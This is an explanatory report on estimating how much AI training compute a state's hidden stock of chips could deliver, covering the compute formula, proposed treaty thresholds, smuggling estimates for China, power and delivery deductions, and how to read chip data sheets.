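# How Much AI Training Compute a Hidden Stock of Chips Can Deliver

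## What the estimate is and what it is for

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers have made models more capable largely by using more of it, and the largest training runs need thousands of expensive chips that only a few firms can make. Several groups have therefore proposed international agreements that would cap training compute and put the chips under inspection. No such agreement exists yet, but if one did, a state might declare most of its chips and secretly keep the rest. How much that would matter depends on how large a model the secret chips could train, which in turn depends on their number, their speed, how long they run and any losses along the way. The estimate converts a stock of chips into an amount of training compute, which an analyst can compare with the agreement's limit.

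### Chips, operations and speed

A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them. In training, the network receives text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and predicts the next token. The training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large matrices. Accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, are processors built for this arithmetic. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread it over many chips, which have to keep exchanging results.

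The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. The literature often writes "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models put the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, or just under 10^15 FLOP/s.

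For most language models a simple rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explain where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, costs about twice as much again. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

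6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The rule fits dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. The rule also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. A single H100 running continuously at peak speed would need about 1,200 years to train that model.

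### From chips to training compute

An outsider judging a secret project will rarely know the number of parameters or training tokens, so the hardware is a better place to start. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues describe a second method, which estimates training compute as the number of chips times their peak speed, the duration of training and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

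That version suits a company with one cluster and complete logs. A hidden stock needs more terms, because its chips may sit at several sites and because a project spends some of its compute on experiments and on other models. The formula used from here on is

C = N × P × u × a × e × T × f

- N is the number of working chips that can take part in training.
- P is the peak throughput of one chip in FLOP/s, at the number format that the training uses.
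- u is model FLOP utilization, the share of peak throughput that becomes useful training arithmetic while the run is making progress.
- a is availability, the share of calendar time that remains after crashes, restarts and repeated work.
- e is multi-site efficiency: the compute that a single cluster would need for the same result, divided by the compute spent across separate sites.
- T is the time the chips spend on the project, in seconds.
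- f is the final-run share, the part of the project's total compute that goes into the one model under assessment. If T covers only the final run and every chip works on it, f is 1.

For a quick calculation, take 10,000 H100s that run for 100 days at 40% of peak, and set a, e and f to 1. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

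This is a little less than the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. The 40% is in the middle of the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues call typical. Setting the other three factors to 1 is generous. If only half of the project's compute reached the final model, the result would fall to 1.7 × 10^25. Errors in the factors also multiply, so an analyst who sets each of the seven 20% too high gets an estimate 3.6 times the correct value.

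### The limits to compare it with

The strictest proposal is the full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get inspectors' approval, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) to leave some room for better algorithms, and they call their numbers best guesses.

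The draft sets a second, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. It counts any new training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. This may well be the limit that matters for a hidden stock, since the weights of many strong models are already public and a secret project could start from one of them.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would also limit speed by requiring any group of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, which assumes the chips run at full peak speed. At 40% of peak, reaching 10^22 takes 18 days and reaching 10^24 takes five years. The proposal remains a draft, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not exist.

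*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four cover verification methods and leave the threshold to others. Apart from the Scher draft, three proposals set thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would each ban it above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. Including the Scher draft, the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which is larger than most of the uncertainties in the technical factors.

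Miotti and colleagues also propose limits in FLOP/s, with licences required from 10^17 and a ban at 10^19. Aguirre proposes licences from 10^18 and a ban at 10^20. If such a limit refers to peak speed, only N and P are needed to compare a stock of chips with it. The 10,000 H100s in the quick calculation have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just under the ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues and far above both licensing thresholds.

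Two existing laws set thresholds based on training compute, which are useful for comparison. Neither law forbids a training run, and both apply to developers, so they would not bind a state with a secret programme. The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

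In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments that took effect in July postponed many duties for high-risk systems and widened the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The published text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

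California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The law's transparency requirements include writing down a safety framework and reporting incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

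The table converts each limit into chips, on the assumptions of the quick calculation (100 days, 40% of peak, no other losses).

| Limit in FLOP | Where it applies | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 3 |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training in the same draft | 29 |
| 10^24 | Ban on training in the same draft | 290 |
| 10^25 | Ban in Al Ramiah and colleagues; licensing in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre; EU AI Act | 2,900 |
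| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 29,000 |
| 10^27 | Ban in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre | 290,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that about a million chips worldwide may have no traceable owner, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out even the last row.

A comparison with any of these limits also depends on what the rule counts. The Commission tells developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, and lets them leave out evaluations and failed experiments. It counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The Commission accepts an error of 30% from developers, who have their own logs, but an outside estimate of a hidden project will be much less exact.

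### Shavit's version of the problem

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early statement of the problem in terms of chips and time. It describes a Verifier, who wants to know whether anyone is breaking the rules on large training runs, and a Prover, who would break them only if it could still appear compliant. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, developers keep records that account for the snapshots, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips.

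To decide how many chips to sample, Shavit needed to know the fewest chips a violator could use. That number is the forbidden amount of compute divided by what one chip can do in a day and by the number of days the chips run. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) would need 3,640 H100-days, or ten H100s for a year. PaLM, a 2022 Google model with about eight times the compute, would need 82 H100s for a year. A projected model with a trillion parameters (1.27 × 10^26 FLOP) would need about 4,000 H100s for a year.

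These numbers are based on the assumption that every chip runs at full speed throughout training. No real run achieves this, and at 40% of peak speed the trillion-parameter model needs about 10,000 H100s. Shavit deliberately assumed perfect efficiency because it is the worst case for the Verifier. A violation then takes the fewest chips, so a random inspection is least likely to include one of them.

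The sampling works only for chips that the Verifier knows about. For the others, Shavit relied on tracking them through the supply chain, but conceded that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which governments might be unable to locate or refit. Shavit concluded that unmonitored chips set a lower bound on the size of training run that the system can reliably detect. The formula above estimates that bound.

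### Who makes the estimate, and which error costs more

A verifier, meaning the negotiators and inspectors of an agreement, uses the estimate to set thresholds and to decide how large an undeclared stock it can tolerate. Estimating too low is the more serious error, because a state could then cross the limit while every declared facility passes inspection. It is therefore sensible to choose values near the top of the plausible range, as Shavit did. But higher values lead to tighter limits, which cover more ordinary use. The 16-H100 limit already covers three standard eight-chip servers in the same building.

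An intelligence analyst instead has to judge whether one suspected project has crossed the limit or soon could. Errors in either direction are serious, because an estimate that is too low can leave a violation unanswered and one that is too high can lead to a false accusation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response to a violation starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project. The analyst should therefore give a range and the probability that the true figure is above the limit, rather than a worst case.

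For a state weighing a violation, the worse error is to overestimate its own compute, because it would then risk discovery for a weaker model than it had planned. If it underestimates, it may forgo a violation that would have succeeded. A verifier also has good reason to estimate the compute from the state's point of view, because deterrence depends on what the state expects to gain. A worst-case figure is suitable for setting a threshold, but publishing it as a forecast may make cheating look more rewarding than it is.

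## From chips acquired to chips that can train

The formula begins with N, the number of chips that can take part in training. Outsiders cannot count hidden chips directly, so they use court cases, company accounts, trade statistics and press reports to estimate how many chips someone acquired, then subtract those that are incomplete, broken or without power. The high end of each published estimate of acquired chips is at least five times the low end, and the deductions probably change the result by less than that.

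### Smuggled chips in China

The best-documented flow of this kind is the smuggling of Nvidia hardware into China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100e is the peak speed of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one H100e. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

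This figure is based on two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, covers how chips leave legitimate supply chains. Resale evidence covers the market for smuggled chips inside China. Almost every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold, so both kinds of evidence should lead to about the same total.

Epoch AI lists alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the H100e. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion (about 141,000 H100e), and an audit of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, failed to find some 50,000 chips (about 111,000 H100e). A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution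 of totals. The main inputs are how much of the alleged diversion really reached China and what share of all diversion is publicly known.

Nobody has measured what share of diversion comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (one of its notes gives 60% as the upper end), partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 H100e by 25% would give 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion is about half that, 530,000, because its simulation first discounts the allegations themselves.

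The resale estimate relies on reporting by journalists who looked for sellers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), and widens both ranges for parts of 2025. It assumes vendors handle about 82% of the trade and scales the result up to cover the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

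The final estimate is a weighted average of random draws from both sides, with more weight on diversion. Averaging makes the range narrower than that of either side. The narrower range is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent, but they are not entirely independent because several cases appear in both sets of evidence. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published range suggests.

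ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a rival estimate of 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because both draw on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security, who estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Single cases can also change an estimate substantially. News of the Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

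Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the gap consists of AI servers that cost about as much per unit of compute as those in the Supermicro case, it corresponds to about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. Records of individual shipments capture far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

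Newer evidence could lower or raise the estimate of diverted chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia has since visited more Megaspeed warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without that case, the list of alleged diversion would shrink by almost 40%. Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with the cases already on the list.

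According to the earlier table, even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be enough chips to reach the highest threshold among the proposed bans, if one project controlled them all and could run them for 100 days.

### Chips hidden from a treaty

Chips smuggled past American export controls would not necessarily be hidden from an international agreement. Selling them is legal within China, and some seem to be in ordinary commercial use. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If China joined an agreement, it could declare such chips like any others.

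The state could also withhold chips that were legally imported or that Chinese companies produced. ChinaTalk estimates that these amount to about 460,000 and 904,000 H100e, respectively. With the smuggled chips, the total in the country is about 1.8 million H100e, and the state could try to hide any part of it. Chinese companies can also remotely use another million or so H100e in data centers abroad. Those chips count towards China's compute today, but an agreement could cover them through inspections in the host countries. A hidden stock could therefore be smaller or larger than the number of smuggled chips.

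Koopmanschap and Barten start from worldwide sales of 20.2 million chips. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. They write "chips", but Epoch AI's total is in H100e. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million have other owners. The other owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, which leaves the million or so mentioned earlier. That figure is a judgment about what further tracing would achieve, and they call it a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

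The bound is more convincing for a private group than for a state, because a state can hide chips even when everyone knows it owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Sales data can also be wrong about who has a chip now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the world's AI compute to Chinese companies but excludes smuggled chips from that share, so any smuggled chips in the sales total must be counted under another owner.

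*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China bring nearly all chips under joint inspection. The group estimates that a competent Chinese diversion effort that began a year before the deal could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal starts (80% interval), without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, instead gives the share of existing chips that inspectors could track down, 98.5%.

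The group's median is about 1.5 million H100e, without accounting for the chance that someone discovers the project. In the branch of the scenario with a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e. Both figures are for a world with about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the total sold by the end of 2025. The same percentages of the 2025 total would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team says a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

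Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling has already brought about 3% of the world's compute into China, roughly twice the 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures Project's range for a hidden stock. The two estimates can both be correct, because smugglers only had to get past export controls, and much of what they moved has since been discovered, whereas a hidden stock would have to escape inspectors with access to sales records. But the 1.4% also assumes that the United States carries out its policies competently in the year before the deal. If enforcement were as weak as it was in 2024 and 2025, the hidden stock could exceed 1.4%.

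### Deductions for chips that cannot train

Acquired chips may not be available for training. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the United States allowed their sale in December 2025.

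Other stocks consist of parts. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank IFP, Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, before export controls took effect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC helped produce more than three million dies for Chinese firms. A factory must package dies with memory to make an accelerator, and each Huawei Ascend 910C needs two dies. Counting each die as a chip therefore overstates the number of accelerators, and a shortage of memory can mean that even fewer get made.

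Finished accelerators need servers, and a large run also needs fast network equipment between the servers. The number of chips to deduct for missing equipment depends on how the chips arrived. The Supermicro case involved complete servers, so few of those chips should lack anything except network equipment. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, but chips bought in such small lots contribute little to a large run unless someone combines the lots.

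Repairs are harder to judge. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and does not settle how well other engineers could maintain them. At least one developer may have managed without Nvidia's support. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports that US officials believe the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, at a data center in Inner Mongolia.

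An analyst has to assume what share of the chips are faulty and what share are kept as spares. Suppose a state has acquired 100,000 H100s, 5% of them lack a server or network parts, and 3% of the rest do not work. About 92,000 remain. If the operators keep 5% of these as spares, about 87,500 are available for training. A separate term accounts for chips that fail during operation.

### Power and cooling

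Power limits the number of chips that can run at the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 MW for 10,000 H100e, or 1 kW each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. An H100 is rated at 700 W, so this comes to 1.4 kW each. One megawatt is therefore enough for about 700 to 1,000 H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the number of H100e per megawatt will rise.

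Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e would need 660 MW at 1 kW each. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts for a distributed run, though not easily.

A shortage of power, unlike faults or missing parts, sets a maximum on the number of chips that can run at once. If the state with 100,000 H100s has only 70 MW for them, at 1.2 kW each it can run about 58,000, or 58% of its stock. Setting aside spares then doesn't lower that number, because some 34,000 working chips are idle anyway. Taking 58% of the 87,500 would give 51,000, which deducts some of the same idle chips twice. With a mixed stock, the operators would presumably run the most efficient chips first, so the loss in H100e would be smaller than the loss in chips.

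Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the reverse calculation, which estimates OpenAI's chips from the power capacity of its data centers. Power requirements can also show that an account of where chips went is implausible. Grunewald notes that the servers a Bangkok firm reportedly received in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 MW, while Thailand's data centers have a total capacity of a few hundred megawatts.

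### Delivery over time

Chips rarely arrive all at once, and those that arrive in December contribute almost nothing to that year's training. Suppose 100,000 H100s arrive at a steady rate over one year. The table shows the average number running in each quarter, both if operators can switch them on immediately and if installation takes three months.

| Quarter | Working chips, no delay | Working chips, three-month delay |
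|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | 0 |
| 2 | 37,500 | 12,500 |
| 3 | 62,500 | 37,500 |
| 4 | 87,500 | 62,500 |
| Average for the year | 50,000 | 28,000 |

Steady delivery halves the chip-time available in the first year, compared with having all 100,000 chips from the start, and adding a three-month delay reduces it to 28%. At 40% of peak, all the chips running for a full year would produce 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above the highest proposed ban threshold. The total falls to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP with steady delivery and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP with the delay as well.

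A delay of this length is realistic. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, according to Epoch AI, and vendors often record a sale when the hardware reaches a server assembler, which may be earlier still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a lag of one quarter and concludes that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The loss is larger when deliveries grow over the year. For 2024, Epoch AI spreads the smuggled chips over the four quarters at roughly 18%, 23%, 27% and 33%. Even if installed immediately, they could have supplied only about 44% of the chip-time that the same number of chips would supply by running all year.

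The loss matters less in a longer project. Once every chip is running, the total compute delivered is the same as if the whole stock had started together after a delay of half the delivery period plus the installation delay. In the example, this combined delay is nine months, so a two-year project gets the equivalent of 15 months of work from the full stock. A state that gathered and installed its chips before an agreement began would lose nothing to these delays after that date. An analyst can account for the loss with either a lower average N or a shorter T, but using both would count the loss twice.

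## Peak throughput per chip and H100-equivalents

The next factor in the formula is P, the peak throughput of one chip. Manufacturers publish it, but a data sheet lists several values for the same chip, and the highest can be four times the one an analyst needs. An error in P also carries over into the H100e count for a mixed stock.

### Reading a data sheet

Data sheets give speeds in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) or PFLOPS (thousands of trillions), with a separate figure for each number format. The format sets how many bits a number takes up and what each bit means. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of sizes with less precision, which suits training. FP8 uses eight bits and FP4 uses four, so an FP4 number can take only 16 values. If the chip has circuits for the shorter format, halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second, but it also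 makes rounding errors larger. INT8 stores whole numbers in eight bits, and developers use it mainly for inference (running a finished model).

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOPS at BF16 and 3,958 at FP8. A footnote says that both figures assume sparsity and that the speeds without it are half as high. Sparsity means that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero and finishes in half the time, but Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if they had been done. In ordinary training almost none of the weights are zero, and they change at every step, so the chip has nothing to skip. P should therefore be the dense figure, which is 989 TFLOPS at BF16.

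The figure 1,979 TFLOPS is easy to misread because it is both the H100's sparse speed at 16 bits and its dense speed at FP8. Specialists also make such mistakes. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists a server with eight A100s at 5 PFLOPS at 16 bits, or 625 TFLOPS per chip. That is the sparse speed in Nvidia's data sheet, which gives a dense speed of 312 TFLOPS. For newer servers, IFP's list uses dense speeds. TechRadar's *Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD vs Nvidia DGX SuperPOD vs AMD Instinct* credits a Huawei system with 16,000 PFLOPS at FP16, but Huawei gave that figure for FP4, and the system's speed at 16 bits is about a quarter of it.

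Even a dense figure may overstate a chip's speed, because Nvidia calculates peak speeds at the boost clock, the chip's highest operating frequency, which a chip may not sustain under heavy load. The version of the H100 that comes as a card for ordinary server slots also has a lower dense peak, about 757 TFLOPS instead of 989.

Huawei's white paper on its Ascend 950, as summarized by Lockwood, gives peak speeds that combine the matrix units with the vector units, which do simpler element-by-element work. One version of the chip reaches 486 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 919 at FP8 and 1,784 at FP4. If halving the number of bits doubles the matrix speed but leaves the vector speed unchanged, the matrix units account for about 433 of the 486 TFLOPS. The published 16-bit figure would then be about 12% too high for training, which is nearly all matrix multiplication.

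### Speeds of the main chips

Most of the figures below come from Nvidia and Huawei. The speeds of the H20 and B200 are mainly from IFP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the speeds of Google's TPU v6e. All speeds are in dense TFLOPS.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
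| Nvidia A100 | 312 | no FP8 | – | 80 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 781 | no FP8 | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 486 | 919 | 1,783 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.49 |
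| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | – | 32 | 1.6 | 0.93 |

Sources disagree about the 910C's peak throughput. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a Huawei keynote, Xu (2025) gave up to 300 PFLOPS for a 384-chip system, or 781 TFLOPS per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* identifies the 300 PFLOPS as dense BF16. Rahman uses 600 TFLOPS per chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of several types in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, and that total is consistent with the higher figure.

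The 950DT is newer than the 910C but slower at 16 bits. Huawei gave the new generation smaller dies, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects, and added FP8 and FP4. It sells the 950DT in several versions, and the table shows the one in a 64-chip cabinet. The version in a smaller Huawei server has 425 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and the fastest Lockwood lists has 547, so a 950DT's throughput is uncertain by almost 30% unless the version is known. Huawei's next chip, the 960, should reach 2,000 TFLOPS at FP8. Lockwood reports that Huawei now plans the first version of the 960 for early 2027, three quarters earlier than it originally announced.

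### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100e conversion compares each chip's peak speed with the H100's at the same number format, so it measures only arithmetic speed. An H200 counts as one H100e, although it has much more memory and over 40% more memory bandwidth than an H100.

Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a chip depends on the work. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix multiplication, divides peak speed by memory bandwidth to find how many operations a chip must do on each byte it fetches to stay busy. At 16 bits, this is about 153 for an A100 and 295 for an H100. Training multiplies large matrices and uses each byte many times, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Memory bandwidth usually matters more in inference, because a chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's weights.

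Memory capacity matters in training too, since the chips have to hold the model's parameters and several more numbers for each one. Rahman compares groups of chips that all come to just under 16 H100e, the limit for unmonitored hardware in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Seventeen TPU v6e chips together have 544 GB of memory, 16 H100s have 1,280 GB, and 50 A100s have 4,000 GB. In Rahman's simulations, the A100s train a model with 250 billion parameters, and the H100s train one with 91 billion. Rahman therefore recommends that agreements limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed.

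Chips with the same arithmetic speed can also differ in their links to other chips. Nvidia built the H800 for the Chinese market with the H100's arithmetic speed but cut the bandwidth between chips in a server from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 still counts as one H100e, and its slower links are reflected only in the share of peak throughput that a training run achieves.

The H20 has the opposite design. To comply with US export limits, Nvidia cut its arithmetic throughput to 15% of an H100's but kept its memory bandwidth high. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes it as the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy before the United States allowed H200 sales. IFP estimates that about 1.46 million H20s were in use worldwide at the end of 2025. They come to only 218,000 H100e, which is about right for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from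 a large body of text, but much too low for inference. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate large amounts of text, so a state with many H20s could do more post-training than their H100e would lead one to expect.

Power per H100e also varies by chip. Based on the maximum power of IFP's eight-chip servers, it is about 1.3 kW for an H200, 0.8 kW for a B200 and 2.6 kW for an A100. A rule of thumb of 1 kW per H100e, before cooling, would underestimate the power needed for a stock of A100s by more than half.

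For the newest chips, the H100e count depends heavily on the number format. A B200 counts as 2.3 H100e at either 16 or 8 bits. A Rubin counts as 4.0 at 16 bits but 8.8 at FP8, because Nvidia increased its low-precision speed much more than its 16-bit speed. One rack of 72 Rubins is either 291 or 637 H100e. Epoch AI's report on Huawei uses FP8 speeds for every chip that supports the format and 16-bit speeds for the 910C. A treaty with a limit in H100e would have to name the format, since 16 H100e is about four Rubins at 16 bits but fewer than two at FP8.

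### Training in 8 and 4 bits

The faster formats matter for a hidden stock only if developers can train large models in them. They can in FP8, since DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model largely in that format on H800s. But IFP reported in December 2025 that most models still used 16-bit formats and that adoption of 8-bit training was at an early stage.

Developers had been slower to adopt FP4 for training. IFP knew of no flagship model trained using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses FP4 but mixes it with longer formats, so the arithmetic has to run on the FP8 circuits. Nvidia had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality, and in the same month it announced that the larger Nemotron 3 models would also use that format.

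Doubling the peak less than doubles the speed of training, because only part of the work moves to the shorter format. Developers run the large matrix multiplications in FP8 and keep more sensitive steps, such as parts of the attention mechanism and the updates to the weights, at 16 or 32 bits. If the multiplications took 75% of the time at 16 bits and take half as long in FP8, the whole run takes 62.5% of its former time, a speedup of 1.6 times. Time spent waiting for memory or the network may not fall, which would lower the gain further.

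DeepSeek's V3 run illustrates the speeds developers reach in practice. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million H800-hours for pretraining, or 344 TFLOPS per chip. That is 17% of the chip's peak at FP8 and 35% of its peak at 16 bits. Other developers have reached 35% or more of peak with 16-bit training. This comparison does not isolate the effect of FP8, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and the H800 has slow links between chips, both of which would also have slowed a 16-bit run.

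A Huawei projection also suggests that FP8 speeds up training by well under a factor of two. Xu said that the Atlas 950, a system of 8,192 chips, would train 17 times as fast as the earlier system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. The Atlas 950's peak throughput is about 27 times the earlier system's if it uses FP8 and the earlier system uses 16-bit formats, and 13 to 15 times if both use 16-bit formats. If the projection assumes training in FP8, the format adds roughly 10% to 30% to training speed, although the two systems also differ in memory and links.

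P and utilization should come from the same format. An analyst who combined the H100's FP8 peak with a utilization of 40%, a typical value for 16-bit runs, would estimate that DeepSeek's chip-hours delivered 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the real figure. It is simpler to use 16-bit values for both and multiply by a separate speedup if the project probably trains in FP8. The calculations above suggest a speedup between 1.1 and 1.6, which applies only to chips that support FP8.

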